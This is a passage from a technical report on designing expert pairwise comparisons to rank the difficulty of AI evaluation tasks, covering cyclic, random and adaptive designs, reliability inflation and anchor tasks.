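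All 130 blocks take about 35 hours at the examiners' pace. An evaluator with less time can limit the set to the 40 shifted copies of the first starting block, which take about 11 hours. Each task then appears four times and is compared with 12 others.

### Cyclic and random pairs

H. A. David studied cyclic designs for pairs in *The structure of cyclic paired-comparison designs* (1963). The paper starts from two minimum requirements set by the statistician Maurice Kendall, that every item should appear equally often and that the comparisons should link all the items. In a cyclic design, the evaluator imagines the tasks in a circle, picks a few step lengths, and, for each length, compares every task with the one that many places ahead. This meets the first requirement automatically.

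Steps of 1, 3, 7, 9 and 13 suit the 40-task battery. Experts compare task 0 with tasks 1, 3, 7, 9 and 13 ahead of it and tasks 39, 37, 33, 31 and 27 behind it, and every other task follows the same pattern. That makes ten comparisons per task and 200 in all, the size of the pilot suggested earlier. The evaluator should number the tasks at random so that the steps don't correspond to difficulty or subject.

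If the pilot shows that more answers are needed, steps of 5, 11, 15, 17 and 19 supply another 200 pairs. Together the ten steps compare every even-numbered task with every odd-numbered one. But with only odd steps, no three tasks are all compared with one another, so the data can't contain cycles of three, which are a useful sign of confused judgements. Replacing one or two of the later steps with even ones, such as 8 and 16, fixes this.

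A random design is nearly as good if every task appears equally often. The evaluator shuffles the 40 tasks, pairs them off, and does this ten times, reshuffling whenever a pair repeats. Drawing 200 pairs independently is worse because, on average, one of the 40 tasks would get four or fewer comparisons.

### Why a chain is worse than a web

A design can be drawn as a network, with each task as a point and each comparison as a line between two points. Bailey and Cameron explain that if every line is treated as a one-ohm resistor, the variance of the estimated difference between two tasks is proportional to the resistance between them. In the Bradley-Terry model with equally hard tasks, this variance is four times the resistance, because each comparison provides 0.25 units of information.

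Suppose an evaluator can afford six comparisons among tasks A, B, C and D.

| Arrangement | Average resistance | Highest resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain: A–B, B–C and C–D, twice each | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Star: A–B, A–C and A–D, twice each | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Every pair once | 0.50 | 0.5 |

In the chain, comparing each linked pair twice halves the resistance of each link to 0.5. The only route from A to D runs through all three links, so their resistances add up to 1.5. With every pair compared once, A and D have a direct link with a resistance of 1 and two indirect routes, through B and through C, with a resistance of 2 each. Parallel routes add their conductances (1 + ½ + ½ = 2), so the resistance between A and D is 0.5. Indirect evidence therefore helps most when it comes through many short routes.

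For larger networks, the graph Laplacian does this calculation. It is a square table with a row and a column for each task. The diagonal holds the number of comparisons in which each task appears, and every other cell holds minus the number of comparisons between two tasks. For the chain it is:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 |
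| D | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The Laplacian's eigenvalues measure how much information the design collects about different patterns of difficulty. One eigenvalue is always zero, because comparisons can't detect a shift that affects all tasks equally. The others are 1.17, 4 and 6.83 for the chain, 2, 2 and 8 for the star, and 4, 4 and 4 when every pair meets once. They add up to 12 in each design, twice the number of comparisons. The average resistance is 2/(n − 1) times the sum of their reciprocals, so a single small eigenvalue can raise it a lot. The chain's 1.17 corresponds roughly to A and B both being harder than C and D, and only the two B–C comparisons test that pattern directly.

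*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* proves that, with n comparisons of d items, the smallest worst-case total squared error any network can achieve grows as d²/n. Comparing every pair achieves this rate, as does an expander, a network in which each item has only a few links but no group of items is poorly connected to the rest. The second-smallest eigenvalue, the first after the zero, determines whether a network achieves this rate. For chains, rings and "barbells" (two dense groups joined by one link), the error grows at least as fast as d³/n.

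The same paper tested five layouts on crowd workers in three experiments, each with 140 people. Workers compared areas of circles in one experiment, ages of people in photographs in another, and distances between cities in the third. The estimates, each based on five workers' answers, were generally best when the comparisons came from all possible pairs and worst when they came from a chain.

For 200 comparisons of 40 equally hard tasks, the formulas give these errors:

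| Layout | Average variance, relative to the lowest possible | Typical standard error of a difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 780 pairs in equal shares (a theoretical limit) | 1.00 | 0.88 logits |
| Cyclic, steps 1, 3, 7, 9 and 13 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| Random, ten comparisons per task | about 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Cyclic, steps 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| Star, each link about five times | 1.95 | 1.23 |
| Ring, each link five times | 7.0 | 2.34 |
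| Chain, each link about five times | 13.7 | 3.27 |

The random row uses an approximation for large networks from *Optimal Resistor Networks* (Johnson and Walters, 2022). The difference between the cyclic rows shows that showing every task equally often isn't enough. With steps of 1 to 5, each task is compared only with its near neighbours in the circle, so tasks on opposite sides can be compared only indirectly, through several others.

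In theory, a star's error grows no faster than that of comparing every pair, but it is still about twice as large, because every difference between two outer tasks combines the errors of two links. A star also depends heavily on its central task. If that task is very hard or very easy, most answers are predictable and carry little information. If experts interpret its brief differently, their disagreement affects every comparison. Johnson and Walters find that star-like networks can be competitive only with around three comparisons per task or fewer, which is far too few for a reliable ranking.

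An evaluator who already has some comparisons can use the same mathematics to decide which pairs to add. In *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, Osting, Brune and Osher (2012) chose new pairs to raise the second-smallest eigenvalue. On a set of Yahoo film ratings, adding a small number of well-chosen pairs significantly raised the information in the ranking, while adding the same number of random pairs had no appreciable effect. Their method assumes that each comparison gives a numerical difference, such as the gap between two ratings, so the size of the gain may not be the same when experts say only which task is harder.

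### D-optimality and the unknown scale

Statisticians summarise a design's precision in several ways. An A-optimal design has the lowest average variance. An E-optimal design has the largest second-smallest eigenvalue, which protects against the worst bottleneck. A D-optimal design has the smallest joint confidence region for all the scale values, and so the largest product of non-zero eigenvalues.

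D-optimality is popular partly because it is mathematically convenient, but it can score two designs equally when their variances differ greatly. In the four-task example, the product is 64 when every pair meets once and 32 for both the star and the chain, although the chain has a higher average variance and a much higher variance for its worst pair. For ranking a battery, average variance is closer to what the evaluator cares about.

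The larger difficulty is that tasks are not equally hard. A comparison carries p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the probability that an expert judges the first task harder, so the best design should favour pairs of similar difficulty. But nobody knows which pairs are close until the experts have answered. Statisticians therefore call such designs "locally" optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed set of scale values.

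Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) proved in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* that a D-optimal design using the fewest possible distinct pairs, 39 for a battery of 40, is always a chain. If the tasks are evenly spaced, the paper's conditions make the chain in order of difficulty optimal once neighbours are at least 1.06 logits apart, because comparisons between tasks further apart are then too predictable to be worth asking for. The chain is still a bad design for a realistic battery, because forty tasks at that spacing would span 41 logits, whereas tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits typically span about 6.5.

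*Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians* (Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe, 2022) gives a fast way to compute D-optimal designs for any assumed values. In the paper's simulations, covering all pairs equally became less efficient as the values spread out, and the optimal design used fewer distinct pairs. But in the paper's two real data sets, equal coverage would have been more efficient than the sets the original studies used.

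At a moderate spread, with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, random pairs carry 0.146 units of information on average, and no comparison can carry more than 0.25. Knowing the scale perfectly could therefore raise the information per answer by at most 71%. The real gain would be smaller, because a design that compares only nearly equal tasks starts to resemble a chain.

AQA, an English exam board, has applied D-optimality to exam scripts. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* adapts cyclic designs and checks them with the general equivalence theorem. For each possible pair, the analyst multiplies p(1 − p) by the variance of the estimated difference and by the total number of comparisons. The design is D-optimal if and only if no pair's product exceeds the number of items minus one, which is 39 for 40 tasks. In the 200-comparison cyclic design with equally hard tasks, the product averages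 exactly 39 for the pairs included and about 43 for those left out, so the design is not quite D-optimal.

In AQA's simulations, its method produced a similar pattern of script quality to comparing every pair, with far fewer comparisons. AQA calls the method adaptive, so the results don't show how well a list of pairs fixed in advance would do. A random design in which each script appears equally often would have been a harder baseline than comparing every pair, which is easy to beat on the number of comparisons.

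### Using prior beliefs

An evaluator often knows something about the tasks beforehand, such as which ones involve cryptography or how long human teams took to solve them. *A reduced basis decomposition approach to efficient data collection* (Jiang, Marsh and Seymour, 2026) uses such knowledge to set the probability of showing each pair. The evaluator specifies how uncertain each task's scale value is and how strongly the values of different tasks are correlated. The method then draws pairs at random, favouring those whose difference in scale value is most uncertain.

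The published formula breaks a very large matrix, with a row for every pair, into its principal components and adds up each pair's share of them. When the sum includes all the components, it reduces to something much simpler:

chance of showing a pair = prior variance of its difference / total of these variances over all pairs

The prior variance of a difference is the sum of the two tasks' variances minus twice their covariance. Suppose the battery has 20 web tasks and 20 cryptography tasks, all with a prior variance of 1, and that task values have a correlation of 0.5 within a group and 0 across groups. The difference between two web tasks then has a variance of 1, while the difference between a web task and a cryptography task has a variance of 2. Each cross-group pair is twice as likely to appear as each within-group pair, so about 136 of 200 comparisons would cross the groups, compared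 with about 103 if all pairs were equally likely.

For 128 items, Jiang and colleagues' fast method took about two seconds, while the slower calculation took more than four minutes and gave practically identical probabilities. They built a design for 452 districts of Dar es Salaam in under seven minutes. An earlier study had collected about 75,000 comparisons of those districts without such a design. Speed hardly matters for 40 tasks, since the slower method takes seconds and the simplified formula fits in a spreadsheet.

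The paper cites earlier work for the claim that the design saves comparisons, but does not measure this or whether the design improves the ranking. It also leaves open whether the design is optimal in any formal sense. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because the formula uses only the uncertainties and correlations and ignores the evaluator's best guesses about difficulty. One way the paper suggests to include a prior ranking is to make tasks that are close in the ranking more strongly correlated. In its simulations, the correlation halves with each place in the ranking. This makes immediate neighbours only about half as likely to be compared as tasks far apart, although comparing close pairs is more informative. Using correlations between subject areas is safer, because they direct comparisons to the links between groups, where bottlenecks tend to form.

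### Dividing the questions among experts

A good list of pairs can still give a poor ranking if the evaluator assigns the pairs to experts carelessly. If one expert makes all ten comparisons involving a task, the task's rank depends on that expert's opinion of it. If personal views have a variance of 1 squared logit, as assumed earlier, dividing the ten comparisons among ten experts reduces the squared error from this source from 1 to 0.1.

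The 200-comparison cyclic design can be divided in this way. For each of its five steps, one expert takes the 20 comparisons that start from an even-numbered task and another takes the 20 that start from an odd-numbered one. Each of the ten experts then sees every task exactly once, and each task's ten comparisons come from ten different people. If an expert drops out, as some did in SaferAI's pilot, every task loses one comparison, rather than a few tasks losing most of theirs.

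Ten experts can share the 130 blocks of four almost as evenly. The first expert takes the four starting blocks, plus copies of the first three shifted by 10, 20 and 30. The second takes the same blocks with 1 added to every number, and so on up to the tenth. Each expert ranks 13 blocks, which takes about three and a half hours at the examiners' pace. Each sees 28 tasks once and the other 12 twice.

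In *Improving your max diff data*, a trade article on best-worst surveys, Wilburn warns against drawing a random subset of questions for each respondent. One person then sees some items much more often than others and some not at all, even if every item appears equally often across all respondents. It is better to divide the questions into balanced shares first and then assign the shares to experts at random.

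Reading all 40 tasks takes each expert about five hours. An expert who reads only eight tasks needs one hour of reading and can still make 20 comparisons among them. With ten experts, however, only two would see each task. Under the earlier planning assumptions, reliability would fall from about 0.74 to 0.66, even before accounting for the weaker links between the small sets. Smaller sets are better if experts are plentiful. Ten experts who read everything and make 20 comparisons each need 57 hours in total. In the same total time, 34 experts could work on eight tasks each, and reliability would rise to about 0.87. An evaluator who can recruit only nine experts should have them all read every task.

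Overlap matters even more for ratings, because an expert's severity doesn't cancel out. Bailey and Cameron's electrical rule also covers ratings if experts are added as points and each score is a line from an expert to a task. The estimated difference between two tasks scored by the same expert has a variance of 2, in units of one score's error variance. If the two tasks were scored by different experts who have s other tasks in common, the variance is 2 + 2/s. This is 4 with one shared task, 2.7 with three and 2.2 with ten, so the first few shared tasks account for most of the reduction.

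*Discrete choice experiments* (Reynolds, Popova and colleagues, 2025), a guide for communication researchers, also suggests repeating some items for all participants as common reference points. In a comparison study, every expert could judge the same five pairs in addition to their own share. For ten experts, this adds 50 comparisons, which provide little information about the rest of the scale but quickly reveal anyone who has understood the question differently.

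Specialists are harder to include in a fixed design, since only people who know both web security and cryptography can compare tasks across the two groups. If the groups are equally hard, c cross-group comparisons give a standard error of at least 2/√c logits for the gap between the groups' average difficulties. That is 0.63 for ten cross-group comparisons and 0.2 for 100, however many comparisons the specialists make within their own fields.

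American college football has the same problem, since teams mostly play others in their own conference. Osting and colleagues found that the same number of games in the 2011–12 season could have produced a much more informative ranking if more of them had been between teams from different conferences. An evaluator can similarly give generalists only cross-group pairs. If four of ten experts know both fields and each of the four makes 20 comparisons, they provide 80 links, for a minimum standard error of 0.22. The links should involve many different tasks on each side, so that one misleading brief can't shift a whole group.

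The number of generalists matters as well as the number of links. If generalists' estimates of the difficulty gap between cryptography and web security vary by 1 logit (an assumed figure), relying on one generalist leaves an error of 1 logit in the gap, however many pairs that person judges. Using four generalists reduces the error to 0.5 logits. When only one person can judge both fields, reporting two separate scales is more honest than using that person's opinion to place every cryptography task relative to the web security tasks.

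## Adaptive selection: choosing each comparison from earlier answers

In a fixed design, experts compare many pairs whose outcome the evaluator could have predicted from earlier answers. Adaptive selection uses those answers to choose the next pair. If experts never made mistakes, this would cut the number of comparisons needed to rank 40 tasks by more than three quarters. When experts do make mistakes, the savings over random pairs are much smaller, and the usual measure of reliability becomes misleading. Nearly all the evidence comes from school essays, design portfolios, images and simulations, and none of it comes from AI evaluation tasks.

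### If experts never made mistakes

Forty tasks can be ranked in 40! orders, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of orders still possible, so no method can guarantee finding the right one with fewer than 160 answers (log₂(40!), rounded up). Merge sort, a standard sorting method, comes close to that minimum. It splits the tasks into two halves, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the sorted lists by repeatedly comparing the easiest remaining task in each. For 40 tasks it needs at most 177 comparisons, and even the best possible algorithm could lower that maximum by no more than 17. At two minutes each, 177 comparisons take about six hours, compared with 26 hours for all 780 pairs.

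Sorting the 40 tasks into five tiers of eight, without ordering the tasks inside a tier, can take fewer comparisons than ranking them completely. There are 40!/(8!)⁵ possible results, and telling them apart takes 83 bits, or at least 83 comparisons. This minimum is harder to reach than the one for a complete ranking. Quicksort picks a task at random, compares all the others with it, and repeats this within the harder and easier groups. It averages 191 comparisons for a complete ranking and 159 if it stops dividing a group once the group lies inside one tier. But an evaluator who could guess which tasks are at the edges of the tiers, and compared the others with those, would need only 90. A rough prior order, such as one based on first solve times, is therefore more useful for sorting tasks into tiers than for ranking them completely.

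### When some answers are wrong

Suppose every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, however close the two tasks are. About 18 of merge sort's 177 answers would be wrong, and one mistake can send a task to the wrong end of a list. The simplest remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority. Eleven answers per question give about a 95% chance that every majority is right, but that takes 1,947 answers. The 11 answers to each question also have to come from different experts, since people who misjudge a pair once will probably misjudge it again.

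Braverman and Mossel showed in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2007) that repeating comparisons isn't necessary if a slightly wrong order is acceptable. Their method asks about each pair at most once and looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. For n tasks, the number of comparisons grows as n log n, the same rate as for error-free sorting. With high probability, every task is within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position, and the displacements total at most a constant multiple of n. The computation is heavy because the running time is n raised to a power that grows quickly as answers become less accurate.

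Under the same kind of assumption, random pairs do much worse. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) gives an algorithm that uses N randomly chosen comparisons to put every task within about n²/N places of its true position, times some logarithmic factors. With only n log n comparisons, that bound is larger than the number of tasks, so it guarantees nothing.

Both results assume that experts can tell neighbours apart as well as extremes, or at least that their accuracy never falls close to 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, accuracy falls towards 50% as tasks get closer together. In a 40-task battery with a spread of 1.5 logits, neighbours near the middle are about 0.1 logits apart, so an expert orders them correctly 52.5% of the time. Settling one such pair with 95% confidence would take more than 1,000 answers, so no method will find the exact order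 from a practical number of answers.

### Active ranking and tiers

In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) allow every pair to have its own error rate and do not assume the Bradley-Terry model. They define a task's score as its chance of beating a randomly chosen other task. In each round, their algorithm compares every unplaced task with a random opponent, updates the task's share of wins and calculates a margin of error. Once the score is clearly on one side of a tier boundary, allowing for that margin, the algorithm places the task and stops asking about it.

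The number of comparisons a task needs grows with 1 divided by the square of the gap between its score and the nearest score across a boundary, so halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons. For 40 tasks with evenly spaced scores, adding up 1/gap² over the tasks gives the following relative totals.

| Goal | Relative cost |
| --- | --- |
| Complete order | 40 |
| Five tiers of eight | 11.6 |
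| The hardest eight, separated from the rest | 3.1 |

With random pairs, the number of judgements needed depends on the narrowest gap that matters and would be about 40 for all three goals, leaving out constants and logarithms. Adaptive selection helps with tiers because most tasks are far from a boundary and can be placed after few judgements. In a complete order, every task has a close neighbour, so none can be placed that early. Heckel and colleagues write that active ranking can reduce the number of judgements by a factor of up to n, and that a similar conclusion holds for complete rankings. Their formula supports this for a complete ranking only if a few gaps are much narrower than the rest.

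Their guarantee requires too many comparisons for a handful of experts. Suppose a task's score is 0.2 away from the nearest score across a tier boundary, and the evaluator accepts a 10% chance that some task ends up in the wrong tier. Placing that task takes about 5,200 comparisons with the constants in the proof, or about 220 with the smaller constants that Heckel and colleagues used in simulations. The algorithm is better suited to online surveys with thousands of respondents.

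The same paper proves that assuming a model such as Bradley-Terry can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, unless some answers are almost certain. When answers are almost certain, methods based on sorting do much better. But in simulations with ten items, two algorithms that relied on the model's assumptions often failed when some of the probabilities did not fit the model.

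If the tiers don't have to be the same size, the theory also suggests putting each boundary at a wide gap in the scale, where few tasks are hard to assign. Assigning tasks to equal tiers is difficult even with a good scale. At 20 random comparisons per task and a spread of 1.5 logits, the planning rule implies that about 25 of the 40 tasks would be assigned to the correct tier if there were five equal tiers, and about 32 if there were three.

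### Pollitt's adaptive comparative judgement

Alastair Pollitt, then a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, developed the best-known adaptive method with a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. Judges worked in rounds, and every piece of work appeared in at least one comparison per round (Kimbell, 2021, *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*).

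For a battery of 40 tasks, the procedure would go like this:

1. The software pairs the tasks at random, which gives 20 comparisons.
2. For the next three rounds it pairs tasks with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After four rounds, about 15 tasks have two wins, ten have one, ten have three, and the other five have none or four.
3. The software fits a Bradley-Terry scale to the 80 answers.
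4. It pairs tasks whose estimated values are about 0.67 logits apart, so that one is expected to win two times out of three. Such a comparison carries 89% of the information of one between equals, and the judges at Goldsmiths found it acceptable.
5. It refits the scale after each round and repeats step 4.

The software also evened out the number of comparisons per item and never showed a judge the same pair twice. In the Goldsmiths trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of school design work and reached an SSR of 0.95 after 17 rounds.

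*Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a larger trial with 564 geography essays. Twenty-three teachers and examiners, working from home over 15 days, made 3,519 comparisons, or 12.5 per essay. That is 2.2% of all possible pairs, yet SSR was 0.97. The scale had a standard deviation of 4.96 logits and ran from −12.7 for the worst essay to 10.5 for the best, which, taken literally, implies odds of about 12 billion to one that the best essay would beat the worst.

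This scale correlated at only 0.63 with the essays' original marks. The ranking could still be good, because two markers of a similar question had agreed with each other at only 0.59, but the correlation doesn't support a reliability of 0.97.

### Choosing the most informative pair

Pollitt's rule treats the current estimates as if they were exact. Bayesian methods also keep track of how uncertain they are. *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons*, a 2020 paper from the University of Cambridge, introduces one called ASAP. Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, describe each item by a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. For each candidate pair, the program then does the following:

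- it calculates the probability of each of the two possible answers;
- it works out how the distributions would look after each answer;
- it measures how far each result is from the current distributions, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions;
- it averages the two measurements, weighted by the probabilities of the answers.

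The average is the pair's expected information gain. ASAP uses a normal curve for the probability of an answer, but the Bradley-Terry model gives similar results. The table shows this calculation for three pairs.

| Estimated difference | Standard deviation of that estimate | Chance that the first task wins | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 logits | 0.3 logits | 50% | 0.016 bits |
| 0 logits | 1.5 logits | 50% | 0.24 bits |
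| 3 logits | 1.5 logits | 90% | 0.10 bits |

The answers to the pairs in the top two rows are equally unpredictable, but one is worth 15 times as much as the other. When the evaluator already knows that two tasks are nearly equal, another answer is mostly chance and teaches them little. The pair in the bottom row has an estimated gap of 3 logits, but that estimate could easily be wrong, so an answer is worth six times as much as one for the top row. A rule that uses only the estimated values would choose the top row over the bottom one.

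Choosing one pair at a time compared some items far more often than others, which made the scale less accurate, so ASAP chooses pairs in batches. It treats the items as points in a network and picks the set of links that joins them all with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight is 1 divided by its expected gain. For 40 tasks, a batch has 39 pairs and includes every task.

Mikhailiuk and colleagues tested ASAP against other adaptive methods. In a simulation with 200 items, ASAP needed 7,065 comparisons to estimate scale values to a set accuracy, and the next best method needed 10,550. With 20 items, ASAP needed about 480 and the same method needed about 1,440. For rank order, ASAP was among the best methods, but methods based on information gain had no clear advantage over simple sorting as a group. The tests did not include random pairs, so they don't show how many comparisons adaptive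 selection saves over random selection. *GitRanking* (2022) later used ASAP with human annotators to rank software topics from GitHub. These topics are closer to AI evaluation tasks than photographs are, but ranking them is still a different kind of judgement.

### Savings over random pairs

*Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2020) used simulations to compare an adaptive selection rule with random pairing. The rule picks the item with the largest standard error and pairs it with another drawn at random, favouring items with similar estimated values. The less certain the first item's value is, the wider the range of items likely to be drawn. For a given number of comparisons, the adaptive rule produced smaller standard errors than random pairing, but rank accuracy and reliability were similar.

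*Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt and colleagues, 2022) found a small gain in simulated judging, taking the quality scores of two real sets of about 150 essays as the truth. The rule from the 2020 paper raised true reliability by 0.02 to 0.03. The 2022 version, which also used the essays' text, reached a reliability of 0.80 with 14 comparisons per essay in one set, compared with 16 for random pairs. For 40 tasks, two fewer comparisons per task would save 40 comparisons, or 80 minutes of expert time in total.

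The gain from adaptive selection is small because, with a spread of 1.5 logits, random comparisons already carry 0.146 of a possible 0.25 units of information. At 20 comparisons per task, they give a reliability of 0.87. Reliability would be 0.92 if every comparison were between tasks of equal value on the scale, but no real method can achieve that because it would have to know each task's value in advance.

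Adaptive selection can help more when the tasks are spread much more widely. Kimbell reports simulations by Rangel-Smith and Lynch, who investigated Pollitt's software for its developer. With high discrimination, which they set at a spread of 6.6 logits, adaptive selection reached a given true reliability up to ten rounds earlier than random pairing. At that spread, a random comparison would provide only 0.042 units of information, so avoiding lopsided pairs could make each comparison up to six times as informative. But few real batteries are likely to have such a spread. Tom Bramley, a Cambridge Assessment researcher who had criticised the method, told Kimbell he thought 1.9 logits was realistic.

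### Why adaptive results look too reliable

The main objection to adaptive selection is that it can make early errors hard to detect. Suppose task A is exactly average but wins its first four comparisons by luck, all against average opponents. Adding Newman's two fictitious comparisons gives A five wins and one loss, so its estimated value is ln 5, or about 1.6 logits.

If A's next ten opponents are random, it wins about five of the ten comparisons. It then has ten wins and six losses, and its estimate drops to 0.5. An adaptive rule instead pairs A with tasks whose estimates are also near 1.6. Some of these were lucky too, so A again wins about five out of ten. The model predicts this result for a task at 1.6, so A's estimate doesn't change. The rule never compares A with tasks from the middle of the scale, which would have exposed the mistake.

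The same thing happens to unlucky tasks at the bottom. The scale stretches in both directions while the standard errors stay about the same (in the example, A's is about 0.5 logits with either kind of opponent), which raises SSR. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive selection can produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data with no true order.

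Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, looked for the same effect in real judgements of English essays. The adaptive exercise had an apparent reliability of 0.97. For a subset of the essays, they also collected comparisons of every pair, which allowed them to measure how far the scale had stretched. Correcting for the stretching lowered the reliability to 0.82, compared with 0.70 for a separate exercise without adaptive selection. (The published version gives 0.84 and 0.72 for these last two figures.) The adaptive exercise still had the higher reliability after the correction, but its scale agreed slightly less well with the principal examiner's marks than the non-adaptive one did.

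The software's developer also had two panels judge the same International Baccalaureate essays. SSR was 0.95, but according to Kimbell the two panels' rankings correlated at only 0.64. Two studies of mathematics work with the same software found a much smaller gap, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 between panels and an SSR of about 0.9.

SSR is most inflated early on, when an evaluator most wants to know whether to stop. In simulations by De Vrindt and colleagues, SSR after ten comparisons per essay was 25% above the true reliability in one set and 52% above it in the other. The bias became negligible after about 20 comparisons per essay, whereas random pairs needed only five. It is therefore unsafe to stop an adaptive session as soon as SSR reaches 0.8.

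### Reducing and detecting the inflation

Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended pairing items 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart instead of 0.67. They also advised against trusting SSR until each item had been in at least 15 rounds with a 1.5-logit gap, or 12 with a 2.5-logit gap. Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, and the company that now owns the software adopted the recommendations in its product, RM Compare. But a comparison at 1.5 logits carries 0.149 units of information, hardly more than the 0.146 of a random pair in the 40-task example, so for a battery with that spread, this gap gives up almost all of the advantage of adaptive selection. At 2.5 logits, a comparison carries only 0.070 units, less than half as much as a random pair. Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity was worthwhile, given that random selection is secure and only somewhat slower. According to Hamilton and Tawn,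 No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme because of such concerns.

An evaluator who still wants adaptive selection should set aside some random pairs before judging starts and leave their answers out of the fit. These answers show whether the scale predicts new comparisons. If 20 held-out pairs are each 3 logits apart on the scale, the weaker task should win in about one of them. If the scale is stretched to twice its true width, the real differences are 1.5 logits and the weaker task will win in nearly four.

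A logistic regression of the held-out answers on the estimated differences uses all the pairs at once. A slope of 1 means the scale has the right width, and a slope of 0.5 means it is twice as wide as it should be. With 100 random pairs and a spread of 1.5 logits, the standard error of the slope is about 20% of its value, which is small enough to detect severe stretching but not mild stretching. Ten experts could judge those pairs if each spent 20 minutes. After the check, the evaluator can add the answers to the final fit, where they supply the comparisons between distant tasks that adaptive selection leaves out.

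Splitting the raters into halves afterwards is a weaker check of reliability here than in a fixed design, because the software used all the raters' answers to choose each pair. A chance result early on can therefore affect both halves. Running two panels with entirely separate sessions avoids this, but requires twice as many judgements.

The pairwiseLLM package, which ranks items by pairwise judgements, builds in some comparisons between distant items. It starts with a chain through all the items in random order. Then, in its first four rounds, it reserves about 30% of comparisons for links to reference items across the current ranking, 10% for items far apart, and roughly half for close neighbours. It stops only when the estimated reliability is high and the scale has barely changed since earlier fits. According to its documentation, passing these tests doesn't prove the ranking correct.

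A stopping rule can also use each task's standard error. *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) used a rule that stopped comparing an essay once its standard error fell to 0.40 or it had been in 40 comparisons. In a trial with 50 essays, SSR was 0.89 and the correlations with rubric scores were above 0.70. This rule prevents a good average from hiding a few badly measured tasks, but it needs many comparisons. A standard error of 0.40 takes at least 25 comparisons per task, or 500 in total for a battery of 40 tasks. A standard error of 0.30 takes at least 45 per task, more than the 39 other tasks it can be compared with. The rule also relies on the model's standard errors, which don't reveal stretching.

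### The cold start

An adaptive method starts with no information about the tasks, so its early choices are no better than random. Chance results in these early comparisons then influence later choices. In a pilot of ten comparisons per task, Pollitt's four opening rounds would use 80 of the 200 comparisons.

De Vrindt and colleagues used the essays' text to choose early pairs. They used a language-processing method to turn each essay into a list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers. Their rule favoured pairs with similar text at first, then gave more weight to the estimated scale values as answers accumulated. This produced the saving of two comparisons per essay, and SSR became accurate sooner than with the purely adaptive rule.

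Text similarity would probably work less well for evaluation tasks. The essays in each set answered the same assignment, so similarity could reflect quality. Two cryptography tasks will have similar briefs whether or not they are equally hard, and pairing similar tasks would neglect the comparisons between cryptography and web security needed to place both on one scale. First-solve times or an expert's rough sorting into easy, medium and hard would be a better starting point.

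### Working with busy experts

As the estimates improve, adaptive selection chooses more closely matched pairs, so experts face the hardest questions at the end of a session, when they are most tired. Mixing in the held-out random pairs gives them some easier questions and helps identify anyone who has stopped paying attention.

Experts also work at the same time and at different speeds. In Whitehouse and Pollitt's trial, the median time per comparison ranged from 53 seconds for the fastest judge to 492 seconds for the slowest. A system that refits the scale after every answer has to choose new pairs before other experts have finished theirs, and one that refits only after everybody finishes a round has to wait for the slowest expert. Choosing pairs in batches is a reasonable compromise. With ten experts, a batch of 39 pairs is about four comparisons each, and 200 comparisons need only about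 five updates.

Reading time may matter more than the choice of pairs. From the fourth round on, Whitehouse and Pollitt used "chaining", in which one essay from each pair stayed on the screen and met a new opponent. For evaluation tasks with long briefs, this means a judge reads one new brief per comparison instead of two. But if the judge misreads the task that stays on screen, two judgements in a row can be wrong.

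With nine or ten experts and 40 tasks, a fixed design is better for a complete ranking, since adaptive selection would save an hour or two at most and make the reliability harder to check. If the evaluator needs only tiers, they can start with the 200-comparison cyclic design and then focus the next batches on tasks whose margins of error cross a tier boundary. They would still draw about a quarter of the pairs in these batches at random and fix the total number of comparisons in advance.

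## Anchor tasks: placing new tasks on an existing scale

An evaluator who adds five tasks to a battery of 40 can place them on the existing scale without ranking all 45 again. The evaluator fixes the scale values of some tasks that experts have already compared, called anchor tasks, and has experts compare each new task only with those. Most of the evidence on placing items this way comes from school and university-entrance essays. The few relevant studies of AI evaluation rank AI models or use their test results, and none has experts place evaluation tasks among anchors.

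### Placing one task

Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, set out a procedure for essays that would work in the same way for tasks:

1. Experts compare a reference set in the ordinary way, and the evaluator fixes the resulting scale values.
2. The software pairs the new task with a randomly chosen anchor from the middle of the scale.
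3. It estimates the new task's value from all the answers about it so far, treating the anchors' values as exact.
4. It picks the anchor that would give the most information, which is the one closest to the current estimate.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the estimate is precise enough or the task reaches a maximum number of comparisons.

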